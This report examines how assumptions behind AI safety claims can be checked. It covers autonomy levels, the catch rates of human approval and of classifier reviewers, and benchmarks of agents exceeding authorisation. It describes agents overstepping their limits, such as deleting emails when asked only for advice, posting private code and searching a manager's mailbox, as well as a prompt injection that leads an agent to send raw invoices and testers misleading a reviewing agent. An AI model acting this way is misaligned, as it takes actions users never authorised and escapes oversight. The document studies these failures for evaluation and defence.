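The scale of the harm matters as much as the limits do. Anthropic's August claims concern catastrophic harm, while an online shop worries about refunds of 50 euros. The shop faces RobotCorp's second problem in a more extreme form, since its agent could pay the wrong customer every day without contradicting those claims. The shop can use the published results to decide what to enforce in software, such as approvals, which customers might falsely claim to have. To find out how often the agent pays the wrong person, the shop has to test it with the shop's own tools and on conversations like those its customers have.

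## Whether autonomy levels can state an assumption precisely

A provider that wants to avoid both a long list of conditions and a vague phrase such as "internal deployment" might use an autonomy level instead, saying that "this model is safe in agents up to level 3". An autonomy level grades how an agent and its user divide decisions between them. An integrator could compare the stated level with that of its own agent. The condition works only if people assign the same level to the same agent, and if agents at that level are about equally dangerous.

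### From undersea vehicles to cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) graded the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles on ten levels. At level 1, the human does everything. At level 4, the computer selects an action and the human decides whether to go ahead with it. At level 10, the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to. In 2000, Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected.

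*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent that gathers and analyses a company's sales figures by itself, but leaves every decision to a manager, is high on the first two functions and low on the others. A single number doesn't show this difference.

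The standard for cars, SAE J3016, has six levels, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a human could). It separately defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the automation is meant to work, such as area, weather, time of day and type of road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that a level 4 car may drive itself only in a certain area or in certain weather. A campus shuttle that runs at walking pace in dry weather and a taxi that crosses a city at night can therefore both be level 4, so the level alone does not fully specify the conditions in which either is safe.

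### Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels

The autonomy scale most often used in later work on AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. The example products are described as they were in June 2025.

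| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Controls the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request. | The user manages the plan, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. | Handover of control in both directions, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
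| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, a coding agent |
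| 5, observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs. | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent whose model, tools and computer are the same at every level. A user asks it about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments, and checks with the user which literature to explore further. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with data analysis, and the user can intervene only by switching it off.

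The example shows that a developer can choose the level independently of the model's ability. It also shows that the level leaves out the agent's tools, which Feng and colleagues treat as part of its "agency" and keep separate from autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. An autonomy case could also form part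 of a safety case. For instance, a developer might argue that a level 3 agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult its user before it acts.

If the developer changes the agent's tools or environment, it has to renew the certificate, although renewal could be quick for a minor change. This makes a certificate more precise than an autonomy level alone. But it also means that a certificate applies only to a finished agent, so a model provider can't obtain one for agents that its customers have yet to build.

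The proposed way of measuring an agent's autonomy level also has a problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a user helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and then feedback, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, whereas a safety claim depends on how much the agent can do without asking. An error-prone agent with full access to a company's servers might need constant help to succeed, and would then be rated level 1 or 2 even though nothing prevents it from acting alone. A certifying body would also need to test whether the agent ever acts without the involvement its level requires.

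### What "level 3" means on other scales

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that researchers have no standard definition even of the word "agent", and their scales of autonomy also differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the six levels of automation used for cars. At their level 3, an agent performs most tasks independently but relies on a person's input for critical decisions. At level 3 in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agent works for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), level 3 means that a human reviews the agent's logs once a day, after the actions are done.

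One scale runs in the opposite direction, grading human involvement from H1, where the agent handles the task entirely by itself, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. On that scale, a claim of "safe up to level 3" would cover the most autonomous agents and exclude the most closely supervised ones.

A provider can deal with this by naming its scale, but the level may still be ambiguous because the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme may be another AI agent. In that case, a level 1 agent acts only on its operator's command, but the operator is a program. A provider that wants a person to be involved has to state that separately.

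### Whether two assessors agree

The best direct evidence comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 20 professionals a data-analysis task and a coding agent, and recorded the sessions. Two researchers independently graded how much each person had delegated, on the scale from H1 to H5. They chose the same level in 10 sessions and differed by one level in the other 10. Their weighted kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

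A limit such as "up to level 3" only requires assessors to agree on which side of one boundary an agent falls. A disagreement of one level crosses one of the scale's four boundaries. If the ten disagreements in the 20 sessions were spread evenly across the boundaries, 2.5 of them would cross any given one, so the assessors would reach different verdicts in about one session in eight (2.5 ÷ 20 = 12.5%). The rate would be higher among agents close to the limit, and integrators who want as much autonomy as the claim allows will build agents there.

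Other studies show that agreement depends heavily on what the assessors are grading. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts judged how much human involvement various work tasks would need, and their agreement was only 0.511 on a comparable measure, even though extra reviews had kept the ratings for each task fairly close together. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers sorted developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI and reached a kappa of 0.94, though some answers fell between two levels. A written statement of what an agent may do is probably easier to grade than a recording of what it did, which is encouraging for a provider that writes its conditions carefully.

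The evidence assessors receive also matters. *AgentStripes* (2026), which grades agents' maturity rather than their autonomy, reports that a new panel assessing the same file of evidence reached the same level in all 8 cases. When both the panel and the file changed, the levels matched in only 11 of 22. The samples are small, but they suggest that a provider should specify which evidence an assessor must use, such as the agent's settings, its list of tools and a log of its actions.

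### Reading a level from an agent's code

An integrator could avoid some of these judgements if software settings determined the level. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions an agent can take, its environment, how agents interact with one another, how they consult people, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

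Several of these correspond to a setting in the code. For example, AutoGen has a human-input parameter with three values. Under "always", the agent asks for a person's input after every step. Under "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop. Under "never", it runs without waiting for anyone. Other settings determine whether the agent can run code and whether it does so in a container, which prevents it from directly altering the host machine.

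Three researchers scored ten applications this way. In their agreed scores, eight applications had the highest autonomy level for actions, because they could run arbitrary code, and seven had the highest level for human input. Before the researchers agreed on joint scores, their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The method was least reliable for actions, the attribute that most directly affects how much damage an agent can do. Agreement there was only 0.30, because developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, and AutoGen's settings don't show what those tools do.

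A clear setting can still misrepresent an agent's autonomy. An agent set to "always" request human input may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues count "always" as lower autonomy, whereas *Recursive Governance* separates agents that wait for explicit approval (level 1) from those that proceed after a timeout (level 2). An application may also have one agent that talks to a person while several others work without human input. Feng and colleagues object that one cannot tell from code how users and agents actually interact.

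Still, two people can look up a setting and find the same value. A provider whose safety claim requires a container would do better to name that setting than to name an autonomy level that may not require one. Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the container. Safe defaults in the harness might therefore do more than a documented autonomy level to keep agents within a provider's assumptions.

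### Levels that change during a run

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) applies the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues to individual steps. If a developer adds a fixed checkpoint where a person must approve the agent's work, the agent moves towards level 4 at that step, and removing the checkpoint moves it towards level 5. An agent may also stop by itself when it is unsure, which lowers its autonomy while a person is involved.

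Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, go further and define the level as a function of the situation:

> autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern)

where the collaboration pattern is the set of rules by which people and agents coordinate and reach decisions. On this definition an agent has no level of its own. The same coding agent may have one level when it drafts a prototype and another when it changes a bank's software.

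A condition therefore has to say which steps it covers. Let L(t) be the agent's level at step t. A provider that means "never above level 3" should require

> L(t) ≤ 3 for every step t of every run.

An average autonomy level across steps would be useless because it can hide a single high-autonomy action. An agent that works at level 2 for 99 steps and then deletes a database at level 5 has an average level of 2.03.

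Users also change the level, for instance by giving an approval that lasts for a whole project, as Tencent's CodeBuddy allows. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained during the task. An integrator that reports its intended level may therefore be wrong about the level at which its staff use the agent.

### Two database agents at level 3

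Suppose an online shop has two agents, both at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A reporting agent reads a copy of the sales database and writes a weekly summary. A maintenance agent has credentials for the live database and removes old records to keep it fast. Both draft a plan, discuss it with the same engineer and then do most of the work themselves.

Each agent picks the wrong table in 1 task in 1,000, and the engineer notices half of these errors when discussing the plan. The other half go through, so an uncorrected error occurs in 1 task in 2,000. The reporting agent's error produces a wrong figure, which costs €50 of somebody's time to correct. The maintenance agent's error deletes current orders and costs the shop €200,000. (All these figures are invented.) The expected loss per task is

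> reporting agent: €50 ÷ 2,000 = €0.025
>
> maintenance agent: €200,000 ÷ 2,000 = €100

The maintenance agent is 4,000 times as costly, although both agents have the same autonomy level, error rate and supervisor. The difference comes entirely from what their credentials allow and whether anyone can undo the result.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's gradings show the same gap. They place both AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at autonomy level 3. But the two differ in "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. AlphaGo, which can affect only a game, gets a 1 out of 5, while Claude, which can operate a computer, gets a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

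Autonomy levels can also rank agents in the wrong order of risk. Safin and Balta add a five-level scale for what an agent can reach, from drafting text with no tools (1) through read-only access to outside sources (3) to changes that are hard to undo (5). They consider a read-only agent that monitors new legislation viable even at autonomy level 5 and under strict rules, because it can't alter any official record. A claim that agents are safe up to autonomy level 3 would exclude this agent but cover the one that deletes orders.

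Even read-only access can be dangerous. If the reporting agent could see customers' addresses and send emails, it could leak the addresses. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) therefore scores twelve separate dimensions, including how sensitive the data is, how it could get out, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. A high score on any one of them puts the agent in the top risk tier, whatever its autonomy level, so low scores elsewhere can't average out a serious danger. But the rule is blunt, because long-term memory alone is enough for the top tier, and so is autonomy level 5. The legislation monitor would therefore receive the same tier as the maintenance agent.

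If the maintenance agent followed recommendations in the weekly summary, the reporting agent could also cause changes that its read-only credentials don't let it make directly. Parisel wants companies to look for this kind of connection.

### Terms that make the condition checkable

The standard for cars suggests fixing this by stating the operating conditions, called the operational design domain, next to the level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending this concept to AI systems in general. For financial agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines the domain by use case, data, scope, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. It lists 52 candidate use cases, and an agent assessed for one of them should halt, refuse or escalate when a request belongs to another. For example, a market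 research agent should refuse to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor deposit more money.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, attaches requirements to each autonomy level. These include the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must supply, the checks before a change takes effect, the records it must keep and its budget. An integrator can verify most of these directly. The following table lists similar requirements for each level of the shop's maintenance agent.

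| What "level 3" leaves open | Added term | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The scale, and whether the user is a person | Level 3 as Feng and colleagues define it, with one of the shop's engineers as the user | Find out who receives the agent's questions |
| Which steps it covers | Every step of every run, and no approval carries over to a later run | Search the logs for plans that no engineer discussed |
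| Access | The agent can read the live database but write only to a copy | Try to change the live database with the agent's credentials |
| Reversibility | An engineer can restore the copy within an hour | Carry out a restore |
| Permitted tasks | Removal of old order records, and nothing else | Ask the agent to change a payroll record |
| Other agents | No other agent acts on its output until an engineer has reviewed it | Trace where the output goes |

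The level adds rather little to this condition. The credentials would still protect the live database if the provider deleted "level 3" and kept the rest, but the agent could delete current orders again if only "level 3" remained. The level does add that an engineer discusses the plan, which the provider could also state directly.

The added terms also protect the provider. If the provider assumes only "level 3 or below", it has promised that even agents with production credentials and access to payroll are safe. Adding an operating domain narrows the promise to one the provider can support with evidence. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture*, every guarantee that depends on the operating domain lapses once the agent leaves that domain, even if the agent is physically able to do the task.

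### The case for a coarse level

Supporters can accept all this and still want to keep levels. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework developed at ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk managers review agents together with engineers. They argue that such teams will apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it, so they use five levels with short descriptions such as "eyes on" and "mind off". They define the levels by who makes decisions because technical details will soon be out of date.

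ExxonMobil's levels partly account for risk. At level 3, a person must approve each action unless somebody can reverse it or the company has another way to limit the harm. A coding agent can commit changes to a repository without approval, because programmers can restore the earlier version. An agent that sends commands to a chemical process needs approval or another safeguard, because it cannot rely on reversal. But the company assigns the level only after assessing the risk with its own questionnaire, so a provider cannot tell from "level 3" what another company would have allowed.

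Regulators have a different use for levels, which is to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, rules may treat very different agents alike, burdening harmless ones or leaving dangerous ones with too little oversight. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* combines a coarse autonomy level with a separate measure of how serious the consequences could be in a given field, such as aviation or critical infrastructure. Both a high autonomy level and a dangerous field push a system towards a stricter tier.

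Buyers could use levels in much the same way. A hospital comparing thirty scheduling agents can set aside those at level 5 before it reads any detailed conditions. If it misjudges one agent by a level, it may waste an afternoon or miss a good product. A provider that makes the same mistake in a safety claim could lead an integrator to mistake an untested agent for one the tests cover.

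## Whether human approval steps work as the claims assume

A condition such as "an engineer discusses every plan" or "staff approve each refund above 50 euros" protects a shop only if that person notices when something is wrong. Software can hold an action back until somebody clicks, but it can't make them read the request. A safety claim therefore depends on the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops. (Some claims also count on the agent to consult its user unprompted, which depends on the model and not on an approval step.)

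### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic later measured how well people do this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

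The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic tried the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that judges actions before they run) takes the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

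If the testers had reviewed every command that the classifier allowed, their check would have added almost nothing, and the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of this drop may be because they made up more of the testers who got that far.

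Suppose a provider's safety claim assumes that reviewers catch 90% of dangerous commands. Out of 1,000 such commands, 100 would get through. At the measured catch rate of 13.6%, 864 would get through, and at the 5% rate for long sessions, 950 would. The provider would have underestimated the harm by a factor of more than eight, even if it correctly estimated how often its model proposes dangerous commands.

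Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing at stake, and a developer whose customer database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have raised the catch rate. The 13.6% figure may be well off for a particular company, but the error would have to be enormous for 90% to be right.

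Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Approval fatigue

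Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They evidently read the plans, although someone who rejects one may just want a different design. Approval fatigue is the usual name for the habit of clicking through prompts without attention. Many users switch the prompts off.

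In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

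A high approval rate is a poor reason to give an agent more authority, because people may approve proposals without reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a practitioner's rule that expands an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. Claude Code's users have a 97% approval rate, which would meet the cutoff even if they had read none of the proposals.

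Asking people to approve more actions can also make each decision less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this by simulating a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, but the simulation covered 125 actions and involved no human reviewers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also expect a slower decline, arguing that people who mostly supervise agents lose practice at the work itself and, with it, the ability to recognise mistakes.

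### Requests that look harmless

Even an attentive reviewer can't properly assess a request without being able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

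Harm can also build up over several steps. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

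Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
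| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence worked better than listing the same facts in a log, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt.

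Volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt caught 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the 12 requests the volunteers reviewed were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. Real deployments are much more like Anthropic's experiment, so a provider that tests its approval step on a short list with many obviously harmful requests will probably overestimate how many its reviewers would catch in practice.

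### Rules that users write in advance

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who work outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

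Yan compared three arrangements:

- In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. This group had 44 people.
- In the third, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

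The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the overreach, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for those who approved every action and 53.9% for those with the automated filter. After adjustment, the gap between rule-writing and approving every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule-writing and the automated filter was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

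The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of these. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every such action in the study without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

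The rule writers saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the overreach that reached them. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them. Overreach can therefore get through even when a filter finds every doubtful action, if a person makes the final decision.

The study is limited because nobody's money or messages were at risk and the four categories were coarse. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. Some overreach is also harmless. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But a provider can't assume that users will keep an agent to its assigned task just because they wrote its rules. Asking users whether they feel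 in control wouldn't reveal the problem, since participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

### Automated checks in place of approval

Providers have begun to let agents take routine actions without a person's approval. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law.

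Integrators that build agents with Anthropic's software kit get a different default. Their agents start in manual mode, and the software denies any action that needs approval unless the integrator has supplied a rule or program to decide. The integrator therefore has to choose the approver, and can choose a program that approves every action.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and the other three led to a question for the user.

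How well such checks work depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted, for instance by deleting remote branches when asked to "clean up old branches". Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked a later version of auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an early version on tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits.

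| Test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's swapped commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | 83% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 93% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 19% |
| OpenAI's synthetic cases of its agent going too far | 90.3% |

The figure is low partly because auto mode is designed to let the agent edit files in its own project without a check, since users can usually undo those edits. The classifier therefore never checked some of the actions that Ji and colleagues counted. It is also known to handle ambiguity poorly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

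Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible only if those people review much better than Anthropic's testers did.

### What an approval condition has to specify

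"Subject to human approval" could describe a specialist who studies three requests a day or a tired developer who clicks through 300. The refund agent's condition already sets a threshold of 50 euros and a pace of 40 requests an hour. A fuller version might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> A supervisor who has no sales target decides whether to approve each refund above 50 euros. The request shows the order, the amount and the customer's earlier refunds. No supervisor reviews more than 40 requests an hour, or for more than two hours without a break. Supervisors stop at least 90% of the wrong refunds that the shop plants among real requests. The software refuses any request not answered within a day.

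The 50-euro threshold reserves the supervisor's attention for larger refunds. The rule about sales targets follows Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that reviewers not benefit from what they approve. They also recommend reviewers with enough expertise to judge the work, which an online shop can probably find more easily than a small company whose agent changes server settings. The request includes these details because Hossain and colleagues found that a request may look harmless without its history. The caps on pace and hours address fatigue, though nobody has established that 40 an hour is the right number.

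The catch rate is the most important term and the hardest to verify. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and offering reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. If supervisors catch all of 29 planted refunds, the shop can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate is at least 90%, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If they miss one, the shop needs 46 planted refunds to support the same claim.

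The planted errors also have to be rare, or supervisors will start to expect them. At one in every 100 requests, planting 29 errors takes 2,900 requests, or about 73 hours of reviewing at the maximum pace. A busy shop can do this in a few weeks, but a shop with ten large refunds a month can't. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may misuse the results to judge their staff.

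### When a classifier replaces the person

OpenAI's *Auto-review* accurately calls its new mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the agent's sandbox, network access and protected files stay the same. A safety claim that depends only on those limits is unaffected. But if a claim assumes that a person approves every action outside the sandbox, that assumption becomes false once the integrator turns on the new mode.

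The provider then needs new evidence for its guarantee, and that evidence may well be stronger than the old. A provider that had honestly assumed a human catch rate of 13.6% could make a better claim by replacing that figure with the classifier's 89% for similar commands. Because "human oversight" would no longer be an accurate description, the provider would have to reword the condition to state the catch rate, the kinds of action it covers, and the classifier's version and settings.

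Replacing human reviewers with a classifier also makes the claim depend on a second model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which reduces the risk that the agent will persuade it to approve an action. But the two models may still miss the same problems, particularly if the same company trained both. Tired human reviewers make separate mistakes, whereas an attacker who finds a way past one classifier can use it against every company that runs the same version. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands. They add that the reviewing agent does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, so a provider cannot cite it as a safeguard against scheming.

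A person may also know things that the classifier can't see, such as that a colleague is still using the database the agent wants to delete. Some rules also require human overseers. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires overseers who can interpret a system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, and override it. A classifier doesn't meet that requirement even if it has a better catch rate, and a person who approves 97% of prompts without reading them hardly meets it.

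An integrator can block the few actions that an agent should never take without relying on a reviewer of either kind. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, block an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

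## Whether agents stay within the tools and network access they are given

An agent may exceed its limits even when the integrator sets every permission as the provider asks. It may use a permitted tool for something nobody requested, or find a password nobody meant to give it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure how often agents overstep when no software stops them. Incidents from the same year show what can happen when people are wrong about what an agent can reach.

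### AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. The user loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that checks only for harm, even though she asked for advice and did not authorise any deletions.

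Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, describes each task with an "authorization contract", which has three parts:

> (I, C, O)

The contract consists of the user's instruction (I), the criteria for completing the task (C) and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction (O). In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. C requires the correct fix, and O includes posting on the forum from the user's account. An agent that posts the user's private code on the forum and then reports the right fix has completed the task but exceeded its authorisation. Unlike an assume-guarantee contract, this contract records only what the user allowed and contains no claim about the model.

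Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped and expanded them into 286 tasks by varying the field of work, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressure might come from a file in the workspace or a message from a coworker.

The sandbox deliberately does not block forbidden actions, so an agent without permission to delete files can still delete them. If software blocked the deletion, careful and reckless agents would get the same score. Each task can also be completed with permitted actions alone. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses proposals that exceed the agent's permissions, but never volunteers what the limits are.

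The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, with 286 runs of each combination and 6,864 in total. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Across both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorised action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a provider can't assume that a rate measured in its own harness applies to an integrator's.

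More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of unauthorised actions, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. An integrator that checks only for task completion would miss all of these.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A provider whose tests cover only prompt injection would therefore miss a large part of the risk.

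Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and field. But they did not randomly assign agents to consult the user, and an agent that asks may already be acting more cautiously. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal it recognised, and Yan's experiment showed that real people are more lenient.

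Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised. Every task in the benchmark derives from a known kind of failure and pushes the agent to repeat it, which many everyday tasks don't do. However, the benchmark counts only the actions listed in O, so it misses any overstep its designers didn't think of. Each run also had a five-minute deadline, too short to test whether an agent still follows an instruction it read hours earlier.

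### Authorization drift

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define the boundary more generally:

> B = (D, T, S, H)

The agent's boundary has four parts: the data it may read (D), the tools it may use (T), the scope of its task (S) and how long it may continue (H). Drift occurs when at least one action crosses this boundary while the agent pursues the user's goal, without any attacker telling it to. In the paper's example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but then searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

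Permission settings can enforce D and T fairly well. S is harder to enforce, because the same email tool can send the message the user requested or one nobody wanted.

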